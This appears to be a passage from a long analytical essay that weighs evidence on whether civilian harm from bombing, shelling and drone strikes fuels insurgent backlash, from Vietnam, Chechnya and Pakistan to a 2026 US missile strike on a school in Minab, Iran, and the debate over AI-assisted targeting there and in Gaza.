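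Of the hamlets under full insurgent control that were bombed in September, 74 per cent were still under full insurgent control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those that were not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control in July, about half of the unbombed ones had moved towards the government by December, but only 39 per cent of the bombed ones had.

This could simply mean that planners bombed the hardest cases. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule that out with an instrument, a variable that affects how much a hamlet is bombed and affects the outcome only through that bombing. They used insurgent control in July and August as the instrument for bombing in September, and held September control constant.

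Dell and Querubin object that earlier insurgent control is unlikely to meet this condition. Two hamlets might both look contested in September, but if the Viet Cong ran one in July and the government ran the other, the first probably still has more hidden Viet Cong members. Those members could help the insurgents regain control by December even if no bomb falls. Someone using this method would wrongly attribute the insurgents' success to the bombing.

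One estimate is impossibly large, which supports the objection. In a version of the model that recorded only whether a hamlet had been bombed, the estimated effect of bombing was a move of 9.2 points towards the insurgents, on a scale where the largest possible move is four. Kocher and colleagues' model passed a statistical test for invalid instruments, but the test mainly checks whether the two months give consistent results, and both could be wrong in the same way.

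Their matched comparison is more believable. They paired bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, terrain, wealth and earlier levels of insurgent control. If the insurgents fully controlled a hamlet in July, bombing raised the probability that they still fully controlled it in December by 13 percentage points. Matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded, such as a tip that the Viet Cong were about to advance, so Dell and Querubin's rounding design is stronger evidence.

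The earlier study is still useful because it covers the pilot period, when planners were not yet using the new scores. Bombing seems to have backfired then too, so the result does not depend on one algorithm's quirks. Both studies rely on the Hamlet Evaluation System for their main outcomes. Critics have accused its staff of inflating progress, and a typical district had 36 hamlets to rate, so raters could easily have hurried their answers. Kocher and colleagues reply that general inflation would not affect comparisons between hamlets, and that a different agency collected the bombing data.

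They also explain why bombing failed as a deterrent. US leaflets warned villagers, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". But bombing was indiscriminate in Kalyvas's sense, so a villager could not escape it by acting alone. The whole village would have had to drive out an armed group that could call on help from outside.

### The body count and the crossover point

The scores at least measured conditions in the villages. The war's most notorious metric was the body count, the number of enemy dead that US units reported. Its appeal came from a theory of victory. American leaders hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong would lose more people through death and defection than they could recruit. If *L* is monthly losses and *R* is monthly recruits, the goal was

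*L* > *R*

The body count measures only part of *L*. In a hypothetical province, the insurgents lose 100 fighters a month, all of them killed, and recruit 90. The army then uses more firepower, which raises monthly losses to 130 and recruitment to 140. The body count has improved by 30 per cent, but the insurgent force, which was shrinking by ten fighters a month, is now growing by ten.

In Dell and Querubin's data, both recorded Viet Cong deaths and Viet Cong activity rose in heavily bombed areas. The death counts are unreliable because units exaggerated them and counted civilians as insurgents, but a commander who judged the campaign by them would have thought it was going well.

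Some officials knew that the figures were inflated and used them anyway. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, contains their argument that the enemy was getting closer to having to stop fighting or negotiate. They accepted that reports overstated enemy losses but treated the bias as fairly consistent, so that the trend could still be trusted. A constant exaggeration preserves the trend but makes the crossover point appear to arrive too early. If the insurgents lose 100 fighters and recruit 120, a count that is 30 per cent too high shows 130 losses, so losses appear to exceed recruitment when they don't.

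In November 1967, General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, said the enemy was "certainly losing" and could not mount a major offensive, according to Stars and Stripes. North Vietnam was still replacing its casualties by sending troops down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. About two months later, the communists attacked cities and bases across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

According to a War on the Rocks article that draws on the historian Gregory Daddis's *No Sure Victory*, Westmoreland's headquarters knew the weaknesses of the body count and used many other measures. The worst distortions arose in the field, where units relied too heavily on the body count as a measure of success. A soldier unsure whether a dead man was a farmer or a guerrilla had reason to report a guerrilla, and a unit under pressure for results had reason to shoot when in doubt. In 1970 the Army's general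 counsel examined accusations that the count encouraged soldiers to break the rules of engagement and found "a certain inescapable logic" in them.

According to HistoryNet's review of his book, Daddis's broader complaint is that the Army measured whatever was easy to count, including shells fired and ambushes set, even where the numbers were poor evidence of progress. People still disagree about the remedy. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) introduces a RAND study by Ben Connable, who thinks counterinsurgency assessments rely too much on aggregated numbers. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America’s Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, thinks the numbers used in Afghanistan focused too much on the enemy, and recommends a system like the one that graded Vietnam's hamlets.

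Bithorn has a point, because the hamlet data contained evidence that bombing was backfiring. The advisers had recorded the guerrilla squads, the unpaid taxes and the missing schools. But to find the pattern, someone had to compare similar hamlets that had been bombed by different amounts, and a summary grade did not provide that comparison.

### The Army and the Marines

The US Army and the Marine Corps fought the insurgency differently and used different metrics. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large search-and-destroy raids, and it tracked the body count, ammunition used and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The Marines put small units in villages to work with local forces, built schools and clinics, and preferred metrics that tracked this work.

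The Marines commanded the northernmost military region and the Army commanded the one to its south. Dell and Querubin compared 302 observations of hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. On the Marine side, the Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed presence and 48 points less likely to attack the hamlet. Health care and education were also better there, but the Viet Cong's political organisation was about equally active on both sides.

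People in the Marine region were also 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the US presence beneficial. This evidence is weaker because interviewers had visited only 13 hamlets near the boundary. Dell and Querubin therefore had to compare places up to 100 kilometres from it, which could differ in many other ways.

The boundary followed an existing provincial border. Before the Marines arrived, Viet Cong attacks had been similar on both sides, and recruits' test scores were similar in the two services. But Marine officers could spend a year in combat posts, while Army officers changed jobs after six months, and the Marine side had more roads. Even if the Marines' strategy made the difference, the comparison cannot separate the effect of using less firepower from that of building clinics or living in the village.

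The Army and the Marines differed greatly in their use of firepower. Dell and Querubin describe a study by the historian Austin Long of districts that the Army took over from a Marine division in 1967. The Army used 88 per cent of its artillery rounds there for "harassment and interdiction", which meant firing at an area without a specific target. People fled their homes five times as fast as they had under the Marines.

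### How the score differs from present AI

The hamlet score measured how insecure a place was and did not identify individuals to strike. Current systems can flag a particular vehicle or score a particular person, which can make violence more selective if the identifications are right. The results from Vietnam apply more closely when an army picks areas to bomb, or when it strikes individuals on such weak evidence that the strikes look indiscriminate to people living nearby.

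Nobody trained the score on the outcomes of strikes, either. Its probabilities came mainly from officers' opinions and did not change when bombed hamlets became more dangerous. A modern system could estimate which strikes had backfired, but it would need data from the months after each strike and from similar places that were not struck. Without that comparison, it might treat the insecurity that follows bombing as a reason to bomb again. Training it to predict enemy deaths would bring back the problem with the body count.

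Weapons have changed the most since the Vietnam War. US forces dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam, mostly in bombs that could miss by the length of a football pitch. A guided bomb usually lands within a few metres of its aim point, so a strike on the right target should now kill far fewer bystanders. The 27-point rise in guerrilla squads therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a modern air campaign. Accurate weapons do less to prevent the feedback loop, which occurs whenever strikes make a place more hostile and the targeting process selects it again because it is hostile.

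## When civilian harm brings little or no local backlash

Bombing strengthened the insurgents in Vietnam, but random Russian shelling in Chechnya seems to have reduced insurgent attacks, at least for a few months. Several studies have found that US drone strikes in Pakistan weakened armed groups even though the strikes also killed civilians. Civilian harm therefore doesn't always cause backlash, and an estimate of the backlash in one war may be badly wrong for another.

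### Random shelling in Chechnya

The second Chechen war began in 1999 and by mid-2000 had become a guerrilla war, with nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers fighting small bands of insurgents in an area the size of New Jersey. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) examines 159 artillery strikes in or near towns and villages between June 2000 and December 2005. All the fire came from two Russian bases, which had 147 populated places within range and hit 73 of them.

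The shelling hit villages almost at random. About 71 per cent of it came from a base at Shali, whose gunners practised harassment and interdiction, a tactic the US Army had also used in Vietnam. They fired at random times without evidence of enemy movement, so that insurgents could never travel safely. The rest came from the Khankala base, usually because of accidents or drunkenness. One Russian commander said that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells" and then claim combat pay. A village's population, poverty or altitude predicted whether it would be shelled only slightly better than chance.

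Lyall still paired the village hit in each strike with a similar village that the guns had not hit. He matched the pairs on ten characteristics, including the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweep operations in the previous 90 days. He then compared how insurgent attacks changed in the paired villages.

| Average insurgent attacks | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
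| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.51 attacks, or 24 per cent of the original rate. Over all 159 strikes this amounts to about 81 fewer attacks (95 per cent interval 28 to 136). Lyall estimates that about 71 Russian soldiers and allied Chechen fighters survived as a result. The shelling killed at least 265 villagers, nearly four for every soldier or fighter saved.

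Attacks fell by about the same amount in villages near the shelled ones as in villages near the matched ones, so the insurgents did not simply move to nearby villages. There is also little sign of a delayed backlash, since insurgents who attacked after a strike usually did so within two weeks.

Lyall suggests that villagers blamed the insurgents for drawing fire and pressed them to stop, and that the insurgents had to comply because they depended on the villagers. He had no direct evidence of such conversations. Attacks could also have fallen because fighters stayed indoors for fear of the next barrage, or because the forests they moved through were littered with unexploded shells. Neither explanation requires a change in anyone's sympathies.

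### What the Chechen result does not prove

The study's comparison is too narrow to prove that terror works, although some readers take it as proof. Between 15,000 and 25,000 civilians died in the war, so the 265 deaths in Lyall's data are at most 2 per cent of the total. People in the matched villages had also lived through sweeps, disappearances and killings. The study therefore estimates the effect of one more shelling on people who already had strong reasons to hate the Russian army, not how many insurgents there would have been if the army had behaved better from the start.

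The design also can't detect a reaction that spread across all of Chechnya. If news of a shelling led young men everywhere to join the insurgents, attacks would rise in both groups of villages and the difference between them would stay the same. The insurgents also responded to Russian abuses with suicide bombings and mass hostage-takings, which a count of attacks in matched villages can't link to a particular strike.

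Lyall warns against extending a 90-day result to the outcome of the war. He notes that Russia never tried to win people over, so no one can tell whether doing so would have reduced attacks more. He also calls random violence against civilians morally abhorrent, but accepts that campaigners can't always argue that it is ineffective.

The political scientist Alexander Downes points to several counterinsurgency wars in which the side that attacked civilians on a large scale won. He argues that such violence is most likely to succeed where the insurgents draw on a small population in a small territory and have no refuge or supplies abroad. One of his main cases is the Boer War, in which Britain burned farms and held civilians in concentration camps, where tens of thousands died.

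Mass violence can work by removing the people insurgents depend on. Lyall cites a Viet Cong official in Dinh Tuong province who said that "people hated the Americans a lot" but were also frightened, so they moved to government camps. The insurgents lost food, taxes and hiding places even though people still hated the Americans. In Guatemala, villagers formed armed patrols against the guerrillas after brutal army reprisals.

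But a government that wins after such a campaign might have won without it. Emptying a province also conflicts with most of the strategic goals armies now announce, such as a stable government. The mechanism hardly applies to precise strikes on individuals, which leave most of the population in place.

### Drone strikes and militant attacks in Pakistan

Pakistan is a closer comparison for AI-assisted targeting. The CIA has carried out more than 400 drone strikes there since 2004, nearly all in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA) on the Afghan border. The agency watched particular people for days or weeks and then fired small, accurate weapons at them. It also carried out "signature strikes" on men whose behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were.

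Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared weeks with and without strikes in each of FATA's seven districts, called agencies, from January 2007 to September 2011. They controlled for permanent differences between agencies and for events that affected all of them in the same week. An agency had 0.88 militant attacks in an average week, and their model predicts 0.68 in a week with a strike. The number of people killed or wounded in attacks fell from about 2.8 to 1.7.

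Johnston and Sarbahi argue that the timing of strikes was partly random because it depended on cloud, the supply of drones and officials' working hours. But a weekly count can't separate attacks before a strike from those after it. If a strike on Friday followed a quiet Monday, the quiet Monday would make the strike look more effective. They found no basis for concluding that the effect outlasted the week, and they had no data on recruitment. Their design could not detect a revenge effect that took months to appear, like the one in Afghanistan.

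Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimated the effect of the whole drone programme rather than of individual strikes. Before it began, the area it later covered had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme reduced these by 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties a month. The damage from the strikes was too small to explain the fall. They attribute much of it to insurgents' fear of a strike at any time, which led them to stop travelling, using their phones and trusting one another.

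Fear also seems to have kept the armed groups from benefiting from any backlash. For research he describes in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir interviewed surviving mid-level members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. They denied that angry recruits had flooded in and complained of desertions and a shortage of men. When volunteers did appear, the groups struggled to use them because any newcomer might be a spy. In the model from the Iraq and Afghanistan studies, the supply of willing fighters could rise while attacks fell.

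This is good evidence that a drone campaign can work despite killing civilians, but the strikes were part of a large package of measures. The United States had detailed data on the local population, intercepted communications and secret help from Pakistani intelligence, and Pakistani troops later moved into the area. Mir thinks success depends on knowing the population well and acting on leads quickly. He says US forces struggled to do either in Yemen.

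### The evidence from windy days

*Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2019) studied the same campaign and reached the opposite conclusion. It starts from the problem that strikes and attacks influence each other. The CIA might strike because it expects an attack, which would make strikes look harmful. Or it might strike militants while they are reorganising and unlikely to attack anyway, which would make strikes look useful.

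The study published as *Gone with the wind* (2023) used wind as an instrument for drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016. Drones fly badly in strong gusts, and there were fewer strikes on windy days. Wind is unrelated to Pakistani politics, so a difference in attacks after calm and windy days should reflect the difference in strikes. An ordinary regression showed no relationship between strikes and later attacks, but with the wind instrument, strikes increased attacks over the following days and weeks. The published version attributes up to 19 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan over the period, and more than 3,000 deaths, to drone strikes.

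The size of this effect is uncertain. In the 2019 draft, Mahmood and Jetter write that one strike causes more than four extra attacks a day for a week, and that strikes account for 16 per cent of attacks. These figures are inconsistent. Four extra attacks a day for a week is 28 per strike, or nearly 12,000 for all 420 strikes. If that were 16 per cent of the total, Pakistan would have suffered more than 70,000 attacks in eleven years, or 18 a day. If each strike instead caused four extra attacks over the whole week, the 16 per cent figure would imply about 10,500 attacks in Pakistan over the same eleven years, or between two and three a day, which is much more plausible.

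The method also depends on wind affecting later attacks only through strikes, but wind grounds surveillance drones too. If militants lie low on calm days and postpone their attacks until later in the week, attacks will rise after calm days even if nobody wants revenge. Mahmood and Jetter found no link between gusts and attacks on the same day, which makes this explanation less likely. *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, a replication, reproduced all the published results and reports that the main ones are robust, but re-running the calculations can't show whether the assumption about wind is true.

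The studies' results may differ partly because they covered different areas. Johnston and Sarbahi counted attacks in the agency that drones had struck and up to 150 kilometres around it, while Mahmood and Jetter counted attacks across Pakistan. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that strikes pushed militants to move operations into cities. Violence could then fall in Waziristan, the part of FATA with the most strikes, and rise in Karachi or Lahore. Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, summarise other research suggesting that violence spread because strikes weakened militant commanders' control.

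If those explanations are right, some of the extra attacks had nothing to do with anger at civilian deaths. They would still count against the drone campaign, but sparing more civilians would not prevent them. Mahmood and Jetter also found evidence of anger. Strikes led to more anti-American protests and more online searches for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video". Articles about drones in the main English-language newspaper used angrier language, although they also expressed more positive emotions.

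### Did the strikes radicalise local people?

*Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (Shah, 2018) used interviews and surveys to study militant recruitment more directly, and found little or no evidence that the strikes significantly affected it, locally or nationally. Shah attributes recruitment more to political and economic grievances, the Pakistani state's repression, and militants who forced young men to join. According to the Institute for Policy Studies' *coming drone blowback*, he interviewed 147 people in North Waziristan, where most of the strikes took place, and 79 per cent supported the campaign. Experts he cited said that most locals preferred drones to the Pakistani army's ground and air offensives, which did more damage.

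The Pakistani Taliban's violence and harsh religious rule had also turned people of many tribes and classes against them, according to an article in War on the Rocks that draws on conversations with residents of all seven agencies. Some poorer families and supporters of religious parties still sympathised with al-Qaeda and similar groups.

Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, accepts that drones were popular in North Waziristan but doubts the wider claims. Shah interviewed a convenience sample (people he could reach) of a displaced population. Butt lists four surveys of FATA residents from 2010 to 2017, in which 59 to 76 per cent opposed the strikes.

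Butt also objects that Shah counts blowback only when strikes create more terrorists than they eliminate. Shah's evidence suggests that the loss from backlash, *bH*, was smaller than the tactical gain, *G*, but it can't show that *b* was zero. The strikes may have reduced support for the United States and still been worthwhile militarily, which is close to Butt's own view.

### Demolished houses and visible rules

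Research on Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses shows how much the apparent reason for harm can matter. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor studied demolitions during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. They distinguished punitive demolitions, which destroyed the homes of suicide attackers and people involved in terrorism, from precautionary ones, which the army justified by the house's location, regardless of what its owner had done.

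In a comparison of districts over time, the number of suicide attackers from a district fell soon after punitive demolitions, though the effect faded with time and distance. The number rose after precautionary demolitions. A family lost its home in both cases, so property damage alone can't explain the difference.

The punitive policy was not selective in Kalyvas's sense, because it punished parents and children for what a relative had done. But the rule was clear, and a family that kept its sons out of the armed groups could expect to keep its house. Nobody could avoid a precautionary demolition by behaving differently. The study covers only suicide attacks, so it can't show whether punitive demolitions reduced hostility or other violence.

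### Payments and aid after the harm

An army can also change people's reactions after it has harmed them. Coalition forces in Iraq made "condolence payments" to civilian victims. Silverman (2020), in *Too Late to Apologize?*, compared records of 4,046 payments between 2004 and 2008 with data on collateral damage and insurgent violence, and found that the payments reduced local violence, whether made in cash or in kind. Silverman attributes this to civilians revising their beliefs about the troops' intentions. However, officers may have paid more readily in places they could visit safely, so violence in some of those places might have fallen anyway.

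An American-funded programme in Afghanistan provides a cleaner test because its aid reached victims in a pattern close to random. The programme investigated 1,061 incidents of civilian harm between 2011 and 2013, and victims received aid in about 56 per cent of them. Lyall (2019), in *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars*, found that aid reduced attacks on the international force, ISAF, by an average of 23 per cent in recipients' villages for up to two years. Attacks on Afghan forces and on civilians did not fall. All three kinds of attack should have fallen if the aid had worked by making villagers less poor or giving young men an alternative to fighting, so the results fit a change in how people saw the foreigners.

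Both results imply that *b* depends partly on what an army does in the weeks after a strike. A faster campaign makes this follow-up harder. The Afghan programme investigated about one incident a day. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, and if one strike in seven had harmed civilians, as in Somalia before Maven, investigators would have faced nearly 50 new incidents a day. An army must also admit that it harmed civilians, which the Pentagon has not done for the van at Barisha.

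### Where more frequent strikes would cost most

Prior loyalties affect whom people blame for civilian harm. In Iraq's Sunni districts, residents did not reliably react against insurgents. In North Waziristan, hatred of the Pakistani Taliban seems to have made some residents more tolerant of American strikes. An army that estimates *b* in Waziristan and applies it where people like the insurgents will approve too many strikes. Better software for identifying targets won't correct this error, because it comes from misjudging residents' politics.

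Control also affects how much residents gain by turning to insurgents. By 2005 the Chechen insurgents were down to 500 to 750 active fighters and could not protect anyone, so villagers gained little by turning to them. In contested areas such as Iraq's mixed districts, both sides need residents' help, and each extra strike puts more of that help at risk. Even where sensors replace tips from the public, soldiers or police still have to hold the area afterwards. Mir argues that Pakistan's army was strong enough to build on the drones' gains, while the Afghan government was too weak to do the same.

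Greater precision should help most with the third condition, whether the violence looks selective. Scholars and strategists generally agree that selective violence works better than indiscriminate violence, as Siroky and Dzutsati note in work on Russia's counterinsurgency. But neighbours see the strikes without knowing the error rate. Suppose an army carries out 10 strikes a year in a district and two kill bystanders. With better software it carries out 50, and five kill bystanders. The share of strikes that kill bystanders has halved, but residents now see one about every ten weeks instead of every six months. If the army never explains the other 45, many people may assume those were mistakes too. Signature strikes and scores such as Lavender's make this worse, because a man can't avoid suspicion if he doesn't know which habits are suspicious.

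Even strikes that kill no civilians can displace people. Bertolotti and colleagues used more than 12 billion mobile phone records to track people near 74 US drone strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012. About 90 per cent of the strikes caused no reported civilian casualties. Yet 4,519 phone users, about 60 per strike, left the area for at least a day, and more than 1,000 were still away a month later. A strike that killed ten civilians displaced about 41 more people long term than one that killed none. Precision therefore reduces displacement but doesn't end it, and an army that strikes five times as often could drive out more people even if it never hits a bystander. The study did not test whether those who fled became more hostile.

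People also need a safe way to act on their anger or gratitude. In Iraq, even an anonymous call was dangerous. In FATA, militants hunted for informers after drone strikes, and Butt quotes the journalist Steve Coll's report that Taliban gunmen killed local elders and their relatives "in the hundreds". *Does insurgent selective punishment deter collaboration?* provides systematic evidence from Pakistan that such killings can reduce cooperation with the United States.

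The statistics may miss much of this violence. Johnston and Sarbahi found slightly fewer attacks on tribal elders in weeks with drone strikes, but their reported averages imply that the data contain only about 22 such attacks in almost five years. Where people are too frightened to talk or protest, little visible backlash is weak evidence that they accept the strikes. More frequent strikes would also give insurgents more reason to look for spies, and casualty estimates for those strikes would leave out the people the insurgents kill.

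## Political costs outside the war zone

When US forces bombed Iran in 2026, they chose targets from satellite images, intercepted messages and lists that analysts had started long before the war, so they did not need tips from Iranian civilians. They also had no patrols in Iranian towns and no roads to clear of bombs. If civilian harm made that war harder to win, it probably did so in different ways than in Iraq and Afghanistan, such as through allied governments, foreign courts, US voters or a stronger will to fight in Iran.

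### Why the counterinsurgency findings don't transfer directly

The model that Condra and colleagues built for Iraq and Afghanistan helps explain the difference. In the model, information from civilians reduces violence only in combination with troop levels. In an air war the troop level is zero, so the information has no effect. The supply of willing fighters also matters less, because a state can conscript soldiers, and Iran's attacks on US bases and oil tankers depend more on missiles and drones than on volunteers.

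Some local effects remain. Israel has used agents inside Iran, and people who have lost relatives to air strikes may be harder to recruit. An attacker that hopes people will overthrow their government also needs some goodwill from them, and an air war can turn into an occupation.

Harm to civilians could also make the enemy more determined, but the historical evidence for this is weak. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of strategic air campaigns since the First World War, found that bombing civilians rarely made governments give in or their people revolt. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter (2001) examined attempts to coerce states with air power between 1917 and 1999. They found that success depended on how vulnerable the target's armed forces were, and that civilian vulnerability made no difference. If harm to civilians regularly strengthened resolve, states with more exposed populations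 should have been harder to coerce, unless fear offset this effect.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The teachers had heard about attacks elsewhere and were phoning parents to collect their children. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting, gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the dead pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports called it a girls' school. No single US strike had killed so many civilians since 1991.

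Early counts were higher. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave a toll of at least 168. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects Iran's clerical government. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two, sometime between 2013 and 2016.

The Pentagon had still not published its investigation by late November, but officials have given reporters a fairly consistent account of the error. Central Command took the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database, where an old entry still listed the school as part of the base. An analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool the analyst used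 was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several times using images that were seven years old, and did not correct the entry.

Target vetting is an optional step in US doctrine that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

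### Whether AI played a part

The table separates what is well established about the strike from what rests on anonymous accounts or inference.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Video, missile fragments, satellite images and officials' accounts of the Pentagon's first inquiry |
| The target data were years out of date | Officials' accounts, consistent since March |
| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Press accounts of the unpublished Pentagon report |
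| AI selected the school as a target | Critics' inference, with no published evidence |

Early reports mostly blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the base would have been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that US forces used the company's model Claude extensively in Iran, but not to draw up target lists. However, that source had an interest in saying so, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

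By October there was more reason to suspect that AI had contributed. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI in unpublished findings. "Overreliance" could mean that officers assumed the software had checked the coordinates against recent intelligence, or that they cut short their own checks because the screen showed a valid target. Either could have happened even if a human analyst had put the site on the list years earlier. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett are rightly cautious, writing that bad data in AI systems "may be part of the cause".

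AI may also have contributed by making such a large opening attack possible. Bloomberg reported in September that President Trump had asked for an overwhelming assault only days beforehand, which left planners less time to compile targets. If CSIS is right, US forces could not have hit nearly as many targets that day without Maven. With fewer targets, staff might have had time to examine this one properly, although they had missed the same error in several earlier reviews.

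Better use of software might also have prevented the strike. A simple search of Iranian business listings found the school, and a computer-vision program could have compared old and new satellite images and flagged the wall. Albergotti's sources said human reviewers could have requested such a comparison in the last 48 hours, but nobody has established whether they did.

Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets is at fault, whether or not it included AI. Under President Biden, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth eliminated their posts and scrapped the policy. These cuts are a plausible explanation for why nobody caught the error, but the outdated entry had survived the years when that staff was in place.

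### The political response to Minab

Trump first said that Iran had hit the school, but by June he was saying that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked about the military's use of AI and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. In July, Democratic senators gave the administration a week to disclose its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The administration did not disclose them. Republican congressman Thomas Massie cited the school in a resolution to impeach Hegseth.

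In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It concluded that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

None of this obviously deprived the United States of anything it needed to fight the war. Other governments condemned the strike, and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, called it a massacre, but condemnation hampers a military campaign only if an ally goes on to refuse something, such as the use of a base. A single strike has hampered a US campaign before. In February 1991, US bombs killed several hundred civilians in a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. American commanders then nearly stopped bombing the centre of the city for several days, and senior officers began reviewing proposed targets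 there. After Minab, by contrast, US forces went on to strike more than 300 targets a day for over a month.

The war may have lost the Republicans votes. According to O'Connor, Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that it had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the midterm elections on 3 November. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the vote, which suggests they thought the school might affect the result. But voters had many other reasons to dislike the war. Iran was still attacking US forces, and few oil tankers could get through the Strait of Hormuz. No published evidence shows how many votes, if any, the party lost because of the school.

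The effect on Iranian resolve is just as hard to isolate. Iran's government held a mass funeral, and in August its foreign minister attended the opening of an exhibition about the school. Iran kept fighting, but the United States and Israel had killed its supreme leader on the first day of the war, which gave it a strong reason to fight regardless of what happened in Minab.

The reaction shows that political damage isn't proportional to the number of deaths. Dorsey and Moffett cite a figure of about 1,700 civilians killed in Iran by May, so Minab accounted for about 9 per cent of the deaths. It drew far more attention than most of the other strikes combined. A constant loss *b* for each death in the inequality *bH* > *G* would therefore describe this kind of backlash badly. An army could halve its average harm per strike and still suffer most of the political damage because it hit one school.

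### What the Gaza campaign cost Israel

Israel's campaign in Gaza lasted much longer and killed many more people. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, had counted more than 67,000 deaths by the ceasefire of October 2025. Israel was fighting an armed group that lived among civilians, but for most of the campaign it did not try to win their cooperation. It relied heavily on intercepted communications and other surveillance rather than voluntary tips.

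Local backlash was still possible. In January 2025, US secretary of state Antony Blinken said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost. This does not show that people joined for revenge, since they could also have joined for pay or protection. New recruits are also less experienced than the fighters they replace.

The consequences abroad are easier to document, because governments and courts usually give reasons for their decisions.

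| Consequence | Date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs | May 2024 | Risk to civilians in the crowded city of Rafah |
| UK suspends about 30 of 350 arms export licences | September 2024 | Restrictions on aid and treatment of detainees |
| International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant | November 2024 | Mainly starvation as a method of warfare, also attacks on civilians |
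| Germany stops approving exports of arms that Israel could use in Gaza | August to November 2025 | Israel's plan to take Gaza City |
| UK, France, Canada, Australia and others recognise a Palestinian state | September 2025 | The humanitarian crisis and the survival of a two-state solution |

All of these decisions responded at least partly to civilian suffering, but only the American pause was plainly about bombing. President Biden said then that such bombs had killed civilians in Gaza. British ministers said they could not reach a firm conclusion about Israel's conduct of hostilities, partly because they lacked information. Judges at the International Criminal Court had enough material to classify only two attacks as intentionally directed against civilians. The moves of August and September 2025 followed weeks of reports about hunger. If Israel had bombed more accurately but restricted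 food just as severely, several of these consequences would probably still have followed.

In a separate case, South Africa accused Israel of genocide before the International Court of Justice, which in January 2024 ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts. The court did not rule on whether Israel had committed genocide. Its order cited deaths and destruction from the military operation as well as shortages of food and medicine, so it too concerned the effects of both the bombing and the blockade.

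American opinion also turned against the campaign. In Gallup's polls, approval of Israel's military action in Gaza fell from 50 per cent in November 2023 to 36 per cent in March 2024 and 32 per cent in July 2025. Most of the fall came before the first detailed report on Lavender, in April 2024, so that report cannot have caused it, although the magazine +972 had already described Gospel in late November 2023. Civilian harm is a likely cause, but party loyalty strongly affected how people judged the campaign. In July 2025, 71 per cent of Republicans approved of it, compared with 8 per cent of Democrats.

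None of the decisions in the table seems to have depended on AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in April 2024 that he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel used AI to identify targets, but his criticism carried no sanction. Technology mattered more directly in September 2025, when Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after journalists reported that Israeli intelligence was using its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acted over mass surveillance of civilians rather than deaths, but the case shows that an army can lose access to commercial software it depends on.

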